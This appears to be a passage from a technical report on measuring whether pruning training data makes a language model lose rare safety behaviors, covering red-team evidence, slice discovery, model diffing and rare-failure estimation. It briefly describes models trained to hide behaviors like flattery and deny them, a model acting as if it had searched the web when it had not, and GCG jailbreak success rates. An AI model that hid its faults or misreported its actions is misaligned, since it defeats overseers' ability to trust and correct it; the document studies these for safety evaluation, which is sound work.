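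expected gain = W² × S² / (n × (n + 1))

In a replay on real online comments, the method's squared error was about 7% to 14% lower than that of equal allocation. The method is still designed to estimate the average precisely, so a developer worried about the worst group would need to add a minimum sample size for each group. Shen and colleagues include such a minimum in their procedure for deciding how many responses people should label in each group.

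Experiments with language models show similarly modest gains. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each question ten times. They sorted the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of those answers varied, then used the small model's consistency to estimate how many questions to sample from each group. The table gives the squared error on a knowledge benchmark as a percentage of the squared error with purely random sampling.

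| Allocation between the five groups | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' approximation of Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true variation, which a developer wouldn't know | 82.8% |

Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labeled answers than random sampling for the same precision (22.9% fewer on average). All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and the study measured only the precision of the average. It did not test refusals or other safety behaviors.

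If a developer used the full-data model instead of the small one, consistent answers to crisis prompts would mark those prompts as easy. Liu and colleagues limit this effect by adding a constant to their formula, which keeps each group's sampling rate to at least 60% of any other group's. That rate could still be too low for a slice with very few prompts.

Allocation rules don't help with behaviors that have no slice. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that red-teamers who reused existing datasets often adopted the datasets' definitions of harm. One participant used BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories, to develop new ways of probing models. A new search method may therefore cover only old categories, which is a reason to leave some of the testers' time unassigned.

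### When a failed search is evidence

The formulas for fixed prompts don't apply to a tester who adapts. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each one on the last reply, the messages are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial must start over with a different tester or random seed, and the two trials must not share information.

What a failed campaign shows depends on two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign reports a failure in a faulty model, and q₀ the chance that it reports one in an acceptable model. If n independent campaigns all find nothing, the strength of the evidence that the model is acceptable is:

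[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]^n to 1

Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. The last column gives q₁/q₀, the strength of the evidence in the other direction when a single campaign finds a failure.

| q₁, faulty model | q₀, acceptable model | One campaign finds nothing | Five campaigns find nothing | One campaign finds a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
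| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

All three red teams succeed against a faulty model 90% of the time, but only the team in the first row is very useful for telling the models apart. One failed campaign by that team is stronger evidence against a fault than five failed campaigns by the team in the second row. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

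A high attack success rate can be misleading when testers are looking for lost behaviors, because an attack that works on almost every model will probably work on the pruned-data model whether or not pruning removed anything. Testers will learn more from situations that the full-data model handles well, such as an ordinary conversation in which someone gradually reveals that they are in danger.

### Testing the testers with a known loss

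To measure q₁, a developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. When the fault is a lost behavior, the developer can make a control from the training data:

1. Choose a behavior, such as directing people in crisis to help, and delete every training example that teaches it.
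2. Train a model on the remaining data with the same recipe as the full-data model.
3. Use a large slice of prompts to confirm that the new model has lost the behavior.
4. Give testers the new model and the full-data model under neutral names, and ask what each one fails to do.
5. Repeat the exercise with new testers and with other behaviors.

The third step is needed because pretraining or related examples may have preserved the behavior. If so, testers who report no loss are right, and the model is not a valid control. The share of campaigns that identify the removed behavior is an estimate of q₁, and the share that wrongly report the same loss in the full-data model is an estimate of q₀.

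A handful of campaigns leaves both rates uncertain. If nine out of ten identify the loss, the 95% confidence interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to almost 100%. At the lower end, with a q₀ of 0.1, a campaign that finds no loss would be only 2 to 1 evidence against one, not 9 to 1. Deleting every example of a behavior also makes its loss unusually easy to find. Pruning may leave a few examples and only weaken the behavior, so the developer should make some controls that keep a few examples.

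*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a published set of 56 models that can serve as controls. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts.

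The percentages are weak evidence of how often testers would find a behavior lost through pruning. These behaviors were added, whereas pruning can remove behaviors, and a model trained on pruned data would not normally be trained to hide its faults. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer agents may do better.

The search's success can vary widely between behaviors, so a developer who tries it on just one control could greatly overestimate or underestimate its chances of finding something else. Through chat alone, the agent identified an animal welfare behavior in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it conversations from an automated testing program, it found the deference in 41 runs but the animal welfare behavior in only 37.

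Testers also learn less from repeating a search if it reliably finds some behaviors and misses others. If each run independently has a 58% chance of finding any given hidden behavior and never raises a false alarm, six failed runs are evidence of about 180 to 1 that the model is sound. If the search instead always finds 58% of behaviors and never finds the other 42%, one failed run is evidence of 2.4 to 1, and further runs add nothing. In that case, changing the method is more useful than repeating it.

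### Grouping failures without a list

Slice discovery starts with a model's errors and looks for what they have in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Convert each input into an embedding, so that similar inputs are close together.
2. Form groups of inputs that are similar and also have similar correct labels and predictions. One setting controls how much weight the errors get relative to similarity.
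3. Compare each group's average embedding with the embeddings of thousands of phrases, and use the closest phrase as a description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their tool for finding weak slices, which are groups of examples on which a model performs poorly, on 1,235 cases where they already knew of one. The cases used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The tool identified 36% of the slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. They warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, because a model may be failing on slices that the tool doesn't find.

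The groups that slice discovery finds can also be misleading. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs to 15 computing students and asked them to describe where an object detection model was weak. The researchers collected new photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 points below its overall accuracy on that type of object.

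Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for groups found by Domino, 49% for groups found by another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant.

A description that fitted the group well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group matched the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all groups found by the two methods. The students also saw different patterns in the same photographs, and all three who looked at a group gave equivalent descriptions in only 25% of cases.

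Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods select errors and leave out similar inputs that the model handled well. Suppose a language model fails on 10% of prompts about medicines and 10% of all other prompts. In a test with 200 medicine prompts, slice discovery could group the 20 failures together, and a reader might conclude that the model is weak on medicines. Including the 180 successes would show that the model fails at the same rate on medicine prompts as on other prompts.

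Chance can also produce convincing patterns, especially when a program checks many possible explanations. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, try to filter out these patterns with decoys. Their method, JANUS, takes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares error rates with and without each one. It then creates decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels, to measure how large a difference chance can produce. A property that stands out from the decoys must also show a difference of at least ten points, in the same direction, on examples the program set aside.

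In a test with 160 questions about linked tables, JANUS confirmed six patterns. The strongest was that the model got 65% of questions wrong when they required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% when they didn't. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed nothing. That is weak evidence that the errors had no pattern, because in simulations with 115 to 160 questions, the true difference in error rates had to be about 36 to 47 percentage points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. It confirmed a 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. Each property in the simulations applied to half the questions, so a rare slice would be even harder to find.

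Decoys had no clear advantage over standard statistical tests. One such test selected the same six patterns and raised fewer false alarms when there were no real patterns to find. Checking the patterns on new examples helped both methods. In one simulation, this check reduced the chance that JANUS would report a false pattern from 23.0% to 8.5%.

A developer can look for patterns in the prompts that the full-data model handles safely and the pruned-data model doesn't. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for finding regressions after a change to a language model or its prompt. The method groups similar test cases so that the original version mostly succeeded or mostly failed on each group. It then runs a few cases from each group on the new version and ranks the groups by how likely they are to contain a regression, based on changes in how the model works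 through those cases.

The ranking found regressions more efficiently than a random order, but it was tested only on software repair. The method relies on detailed logs of an AI agent's actions, and a short refusal provides much less to analyze.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) gives very small groups a lower priority because they may be noise, so a ranking like this could push a lost safety behavior to the bottom. A developer looking for rare losses should also read the small groups and test any worrying ones with new prompts.

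A person can also help a program expand a small group of related errors, a method called active slice discovery. The program shows the person an error, and the person judges whether it belongs with those already found. The program uses these answers to choose the next example, often one whose membership is most uncertain. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tried this on online comments labeled for toxicity, using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to represent the comments.

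For a slice based on readers' disagreement with a comment, the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. A few hundred labels were also enough for slices about women or Christians, which have distinctive vocabulary, but some slices based on readers' reactions barely improved with fewer than 1,000. Because people had defined all the slices in advance, the experiment shows that the method can find more examples of a suspected category from relatively few labels, but doesn't show whether it can discover categories nobody suspected.

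Every version of slice discovery depends on detected errors. If no test prompt involves a person in crisis, there are no failures of that kind to group. If the judge counts an answer without a helpline as safe, the program won't treat it as an error.

### Describing how two models differ

Model diffing means giving two models the same prompts and looking for systematic differences between their answers, whether good, bad or neutral. Nobody has to label errors first. Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

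In one method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program groups similar differences, and the language model writes a short description of each group, such as "gives shorter answers". The program discards a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model. The other method passes all the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder, picks the features that appear much more often with one model's answers, and turns them into similar descriptions.

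Kempf and colleagues then judged the resulting descriptions by five measures, calculating the first two on 500 new prompts:

- Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behavior appears.
- Accuracy is how often the description points to the right model when the behavior appears.
- Interestingness is a rating from 1 to 5 of how much the difference would matter if it were real.
- Abstraction is a rating from 1 to 5, from details such as punctuation up to general habits.
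- Acceptance rate is the share of descriptions that a judge model confirms on the original prompts.

The two methods did about equally well on the first three measures. The method based on a language model gave more abstract descriptions, which are usually easier to connect to a safety behavior. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found that one version used more tables, while the other method found more of the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table.

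Two experiments used models with known changes. In one, the researchers had fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, which also made it give harmful advice more generally. Both methods found this. The language-model method reported that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, a description with 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%. It also found that the model's answers had become much shorter, with 94.2% accuracy and a frequency of 82.6%.

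Earlier research combined the two measures into a single score, which Kempf and colleagues show is equivalent to:

combined score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

The harmful advice scores 0.03 and the shorter answers 0.73. A developer who read only the descriptions with the highest combined scores could learn about the model's style but miss the harmful advice. For rare safety behaviors, it makes more sense to look for highly accurate descriptions of behavior with serious consequences, even when its frequency is low.

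In the other experiment, a fine-tuned Gemma model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this and instead reported that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the training. The researchers later found that few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed the assumption, and that the model seldom showed it even on those.

Lost crisis behaviors could go undetected in the same way, because most random samples of 1,000 messages would contain no sign of psychosis or mania. A developer can make detection more likely by choosing prompts from areas of risk, such as health, relationships and money, without specifying what the model should do in each. Kempf and colleagues likewise recommend choosing prompts to suit the behaviors of interest, and say that nobody has yet tested these methods thoroughly enough for a safety audit to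 rely on them alone.

Before blaming pruning for a difference, a developer should run the same comparison on two models trained on the full data with different seeds. It also helps to test a model with one behavior deliberately removed, to see whether the method can find a loss of that size with the chosen prompts.

Researchers with access to the models' parameters can compare internal features as well as answers, which might reveal a change that the chosen prompts rarely bring out. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents such a method as a first step in finding "unknown unknowns", with other tests needed to confirm the results. A feature in the full-data model but not in the pruned-data model suggests where to look for a lost behavior.

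## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

Red-teamers can find a harmful answer without learning how often the model gives it, and a slice test can measure the rate only if the answer turns up in the sample. When harmful answers are too rare to count, a developer can try to estimate their probability. This is possible because anyone with access to a language model's parameters can calculate how likely it is to give a particular answer, even one it has never produced.

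If a full-data model gives a dangerous answer to some request once in 100,000 attempts, a test of 500 answers would find no failure 99.5% of the time. By the rule of three, that result shows only that the rate is below 0.6%, which is 600 times the true rate. A million attempts would still produce about ten dangerous answers.

Suppose pruning raises the rate of dangerous answers tenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. A test of 500 answers would still have a 95% chance of finding no dangerous ones, although a million uses would produce about 100. A developer would need more than 80,000 answers from each of the models trained on the full and pruned sets to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise by counting dangerous answers.

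### Harmful answers that appear only after many attempts

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. They first had each model answer every question once, always picking the most likely word, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each question. The table shows the share of questions with at least one answer that their judge marked as harmful.

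| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5 7B in small samples, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per question. More sampling could also reverse the ranking of full-data and pruned-data models.

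The figures for 10,000 answers may be too high, because a judge's false alarms build up with repeated sampling.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled answer to it shows a given behavior. They found that the largest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries rise in a fairly regular way as the set grows. Their forecast has five steps:

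1. Collect a set of queries, such as 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
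5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, then convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. If we write p as 10 to the power of −k, the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor. This invented example uses a factor of two-thirds and two measured points instead of the usual ten.

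| Number of queries | k | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

Extending the line quickly magnifies small errors. If the second measurement had been 1 in 32,000, the last forecast would have been about 1 in 350. A line through ten points is steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

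They tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with about 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or a keyword in it. The table compares the method's average errors with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 50 means the forecasts were too high or too low by a factor of 50 on average, with the average taken on a logarithmic scale.

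| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 300 |

Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were that close, so the rest must have missed by very large factors to produce an average error of 50. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

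The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for a keyword. The average error was a factor of about 1.5. However, the failures in this experiment had to be much more common, because repeated sampling can't measure very small probabilities.

Forecast errors of a factor of 20 or 50 could easily hide a tenfold rise in the probability of harmful outputs after pruning. Using the same queries for both models might cancel some of the error, but Jones and colleagues didn't test such comparisons or give confidence intervals for their forecasts.

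### Whether future queries resemble the tested ones

The forecast assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model and users who find new uses for it break this assumption.

Pruning could also cause failures that can't be forecast from ordinary queries. Suppose the pruned-data model handles almost everything as before but fails badly on one query in 10,000, such as those about a particular overdose. A test set of 1,000 queries would contain no such query about 90% of the time. The ten highest scores would then come from unrelated queries, and extending the line through them would not reveal the loss.

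Real conversations are the most direct source of representative queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has a new model write the next response. They used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, then compared the predictions with what happened after release.

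Across several GPT-5 releases, the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.75. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfectly matched environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A developer comparing a model trained on the full data with one trained on the pruned data should therefore run both with the same software, tools and instructions.

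This method still relies on counting failures, so it can miss very rare ones. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling, a long-established statistical method, applies the same idea to a model's answers. The developer draws answers from a proposal model, a related model that fails more often than the one under test. The developer then weights each answer by how likely it is under the tested model relative to the proposal model:

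estimated failure rate = (1/k) × sum of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here k is the number of answers, p(x) is the probability the tested model assigns to answer x, and q(x) is the probability the proposal model assigns it. The judge's verdict, h(x), is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can.

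In this invented example, the tested model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving one of two harmful answers to a prompt. The proposal model gives each of these answers 1,000 times as often.

| Answer | Tested model, p | Proposal model, q | Weight, p/q | Expected number in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 40 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 10 |
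| All safe answers | 0.9999 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 450 |

The 50 harmful answers have a total weight of 0.05. Dividing this by 500 gives 0.0001, the true rate. The standard error is about 13% of the estimate. Simply counting harmful answers would require about 550,000 answers to reach the same precision.

Angell and colleagues used altered copies of the tested models as proposal models. These copies were more likely to give harmful answers. They report that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

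Their check is weakest for the rarest failures. They compared their estimates with results from 10,000 ordinary answers. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that sample would contain one failure on average, and one observed failure is compatible with any rate between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. They also excluded questions for which ordinary sampling found no failure.

More efficient estimation made it practical to test many wordings of the same question, and failure rates varied widely between them. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst of 25 rewordings. Ordinary sampling showed a similar pattern. With 100 attempts per wording, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5 of 100 questions in their original wording and to 31 in their worst rewording. A developer who finds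 no change between two models on one wording has therefore learned little about the behavior as a whole.

Importance sampling can also select prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), for example, describes how to learn which kinds of prompt a model tends to fail on, test more of those and reweight the results. For models that fail on about 0.01% to 0.1% of prompts, the standard errors were about 1% of the estimates. To look for lost behaviors, a developer would have to learn which kinds of prompt the model trained on the pruned data tends to fail on too, since the model trained on the full data may fail on different ones.

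### When a few answers dominate the estimate

Importance sampling works well in the example because the proposal model makes both harmful answers more common by the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows what happens otherwise:

(standard error / true rate)² = [(1 − r) / r + D / r] / k

Here r is how often the proposal model fails, and D measures how unevenly it favors some harmful answers over others. D is zero if the proposal model makes all harmful answers more common by the same factor.

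Suppose the proposal model still gives answer A 8% of the time but gives answer B only once in 100,000. Answer B now has a weight of 2. In 99.5% of runs, the 500 answers don't include B, so the estimate is close to 0.00008 and looks stable. In the rare run that includes B once, the estimate jumps to about 0.004, or 40 times the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average, but its standard error has grown from 13% to about 280% of the true rate.

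Large weights are hard to avoid in long answers because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the tested model gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the proposal model does, the weight is about 17,000.

Checking how much the observed weights vary can reveal some of these problems. But Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out that stable weights don't prove that the sample covers every important kind of failure, because the neglected answers are the ones least likely to appear in it.

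Their own method changes the proposal model step by step, making the failure more common while limiting how far the model drifts from the original. They tested it on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could verify independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For the easiest events to verify, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

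When each estimate used 128 answers from a small model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Errors that large in two separate estimates could hide a tenfold rise in probability or make one appear when nothing had changed.

Missed failures are a particular concern with pruning because the pruned-data model may fail in new ways. Suppose the full-data and pruned-data models both give harmful answer A once in 100,000 attempts, and the pruned-data model also gives a new kind of harmful answer, B, nine times in 100,000. If the proposal model almost never gives B, both estimates will probably be 1 in 100,000, and the tenfold rise will go unnoticed. For example, a proposal model altered to comply with dangerous requests may seldom produce a polite, sympathetic answer that leaves out a crisis helpline.

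In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample directly from the tested model instead of using a proposal model. They regularly shift sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This removes the mismatch between the proposal model and the tested model, but the method could still undersample harmful answers that begin like safe ones.

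A judge's false alarms can distort an estimate more in importance sampling than in ordinary counting. In the first example, a real failure has a weight of 0.001 and a safe answer has an average weight of 1.11. If the judge wrongly flags one typical safe answer out of 500, the estimate rises by 0.0022, which is 22 times the true rate. People should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights before relying on the estimate.

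### Testing a model whose probabilities are hidden

Importance sampling requires the probabilities a model gives to its answers, which companies often don't provide. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only sending prompts and reading responses.

The method starts with a fixed distribution of prompts, which a program generates by drawing random numbers and using a separate, openly available model to turn them into 40-token strings. The developer sends 1,000 of these prompts to the tested model and scores the severity of each response. The program keeps the 100 prompts with the most severe responses and makes small random changes to them, accepting a new prompt only if its response is at least as severe as the least severe of those 100. This produces another set of 1,000 prompts, and the process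 repeats until enough responses reach the severity of interest.

Each round restricts attention to the worst tenth of the previous set, so the probability is:

estimated probability = 0.1^(number of completed rounds) × share of the last set that reaches the target

One test measured how often Qwen3-14B writes at least 20,000 tokens. The cutoff was 440 tokens in the first round and 645 in the second, and 33.1% of the final set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%, from 2,800 responses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimate was about 0.03%, from 3,700 responses.

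Eshra and colleagues tested only overlong and repetitive responses, not harmful content. The average estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling in four comparisons. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

The method needs a severity score with intermediate levels, such as length. If a judge scores every refusal zero, the worst tenth of the first set may all be ordinary refusals, and the program can't rank them by how close they are to failure. Looking for missing helpline referrals would require a finer score, perhaps one that rates how fully a response recognizes danger and offers help.

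The results also depend on the prompts. When the prompts came from a different helper model, one Nemotron model's estimated rate of overlong responses fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures aren't estimates of how often users would see these behaviors. The figures are still useful for comparing a model trained on the full data with one trained on the pruned data, provided both receive prompts from the same distribution.

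### Predicting how many answers come before a failure

A developer can ask how many answers a model will probably give to a prompt before one is unsafe, instead of estimating a failure rate. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on this number in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. With a target of 90%, the first unsafe answer should come no earlier than the bound for at least 90% of new prompts.

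For a prompt with a known failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the ideal bound is about 1,050 answers, and for a rate of 1 in 100,000 it is about 10,500. In practice the rates are unknown, so the researchers train a program to predict the bound from the prompt, then correct its predictions using a separate set of prompts.

Many of those prompts produce no unsafe answer before the sampling budget runs out. The method handles this with statistics that medical researchers use when a trial ends before some patients have had the event being studied. Before sampling, a program chooses how many answers to collect for each prompt, possibly none, and records the probability of that choice. It uses these probabilities to reweight the results, then sets the predictions as high as possible while keeping the estimated share of early failures at or below 10%.

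Davidov and colleagues tested this by having a small Llama model complete 99,442 half-sentences, generating about 30 million responses. The bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every sampling budget they tried. Once calibrated, the program can predict a bound for a new prompt without sampling any responses.

The guarantee applies to prompts on average, not to each group of prompts. If crisis messages make up 2% of prompts, the bounds could fail for all of them and still hold for 90% of all prompts. The researchers also treated an automated toxicity classifier's labels as correct.

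Comparing the bounds of two models can be misleading, because a lower bound of 1,000 doesn't rule out a true figure of 10,000. The experiment also capped its bounds below 2,400, so bounds for failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 would differ by little more than a factor of two.

A better comparison uses the full-data model's bounds to test the pruned-data model. The developer samples the pruned-data model's answers to fresh prompts and records the share of prompts on which it fails before reaching the bound. If that share is significantly above 10%, the pruned-data model is failing sooner than the bounds predict. For a prompt with exactly a 10% chance of an early failure, a tenfold rise in the failure rate would increase that chance to about 65%. The test requires many answers when the bounds are high, so it is most practical for a short list of serious risks.

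### Putting an interval on the ratio of two rates

With any of these methods, the prompts, instructions, temperature, answer-length limit and judge should be the same for both models. Some other steps have to differ.

| Method | Keep the same | Do separately for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecast | Queries and definition of a harmful answer | Measure elicitation probabilities and fit the line |
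| Importance sampling | Prompts and definition of a harmful answer | Build a proposal model |
| Black-box estimation | Prompt distribution, severity score and final target | Set the intermediate cutoffs |
| Bound on answers before a failure | Fresh test prompts and the full-data model's bounds | Sample answers and record early failures |

For importance sampling, the developer can then draw half the answers from each of the two proposal models and use the average of their probabilities as q(x). The developer can use the same answers to estimate both failure rates. Sampling from both models gives better coverage if pruning has introduced a kind of failure that only one of them produces often.

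Let F be the full-data model's estimated failure rate and P the pruned-data model's. If the two estimates are independent and reasonably precise, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio P/F is:

(P/F) ÷ e^(1.96 × s) to (P/F) × e^(1.96 × s), where s = √(s_F² + s_P²)

Here s_F and s_P are the standard errors divided by the estimates. If F is 1 in 100,000, P is 1 in 10,000 and both standard errors are 30% of the estimates, the interval runs from about 4.4 to 23, which is good evidence of a large rise. If the developer uses the same answers or prompts for both models, the estimates are no longer independent, and resampling whole families of prompts and recalculating the ratio each time is safer.

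Counting gives a much wider interval. If 100,000 answers from each model include one failure by the full-data model and ten by the pruned-data model, an exact interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 430. If neither model fails, the ratio is undefined. Williams and colleagues handle zeros by adding half a failure to each count and one to each sample size, which makes the ratio calculable but adds no evidence. With this correction, two runs of 500 answers with no failures give a ratio of exactly 1, even if one model's true failure rate is ten times the other's.

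The interval for importance sampling can also be too narrow, because the standard error reflects only the sampled answers. A developer can repeat the estimate with a different proposal model and see whether the ratio changes. The developer can also test the method on a more common failure, with a rate of perhaps 1%, and compare the result with ordinary counting. If the two estimates agree, that is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy for much rarer failures.

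An average over prompts, like a benchmark score, can hide a rise in one kind of harmful output. For each serious risk, developers should therefore calculate a separate ratio of the harmful output rate of the model trained on the pruned set to that of the model trained on the full set. If the judge mistakes harmless outputs for harmful ones, this ratio moves closer to 1, and a larger sample doesn't correct the error.

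## Showing that the missing data caused the loss

Suppose a developer tests one model trained on the full dataset and one trained on the pruned dataset, and finds that the second points far fewer people in crisis to help. This comparison does not yet show that losing particular examples caused the difference. The training seed, a shorter training run, or the amount of data removed could each explain it, and each would call for a different remedy. The developer has to train more models to tell these causes apart. The developer can also examine the discarded examples directly, which takes far fewer resources and can begin before any training.

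### Three training sets

The basic experiment trains models by the same recipe on the full dataset, on the pruned set and on a random subset of the same size as the pruned set. If F, P and R are the average failure rates of the resulting models on one slice, then:

P − F = (R − F) + (P − R)

The left side, P − F, is the total effect of pruning. R − F is the effect of having less data, and P − R is the effect of which examples the selection method kept. If crisis referrals disappear with both smaller training sets, pruning removed too much data for a behavior with so few examples. If they disappear only with the pruned set, the selection method caused the loss.

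In an experiment of this kind, *Follow the Gradient* removed the fifth of Tülu 3 that seemed most likely to weaken safety, then compared training on the rest with training on the full data and on a random four-fifths. The table gives average success rates over three training seeds for GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request.

| Model | Full data | Random 80% | Selected 80% |
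|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

On the largest model, training on the selected subset instead of the full data lowered the success rate by 4.7 points, but removing examples at random also lowered it by 2.0. Without the random subset, a reader would credit the selection method with the whole improvement. On Qwen, the selected subset lowered the rate by 10.7 points and random removal raised it by 4.3, so the choice of examples made a difference of 15 points. The standard errors range from 0.3 to 2.4 points, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

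Drawing a new random subset for each training seed is best. A single draw might, by chance, keep or lose nearly all the examples of a rare behavior, and that would affect every model trained on it.

### Fewer examples also mean fewer training steps

A model updates its parameters once per batch of examples, so:

training steps = examples × passes through the data / batch size

With 50,000 examples, three passes and batches of 100, the full-data model trains for 1,500 steps. A model trained on a pruned subset a tenth that size trains for 150 steps, as does one trained on a random subset of the same size, so a difference between these two models can't come from the number of steps. It could still come from the amount of text if one subset has much longer answers, so the developer should compare token counts too.

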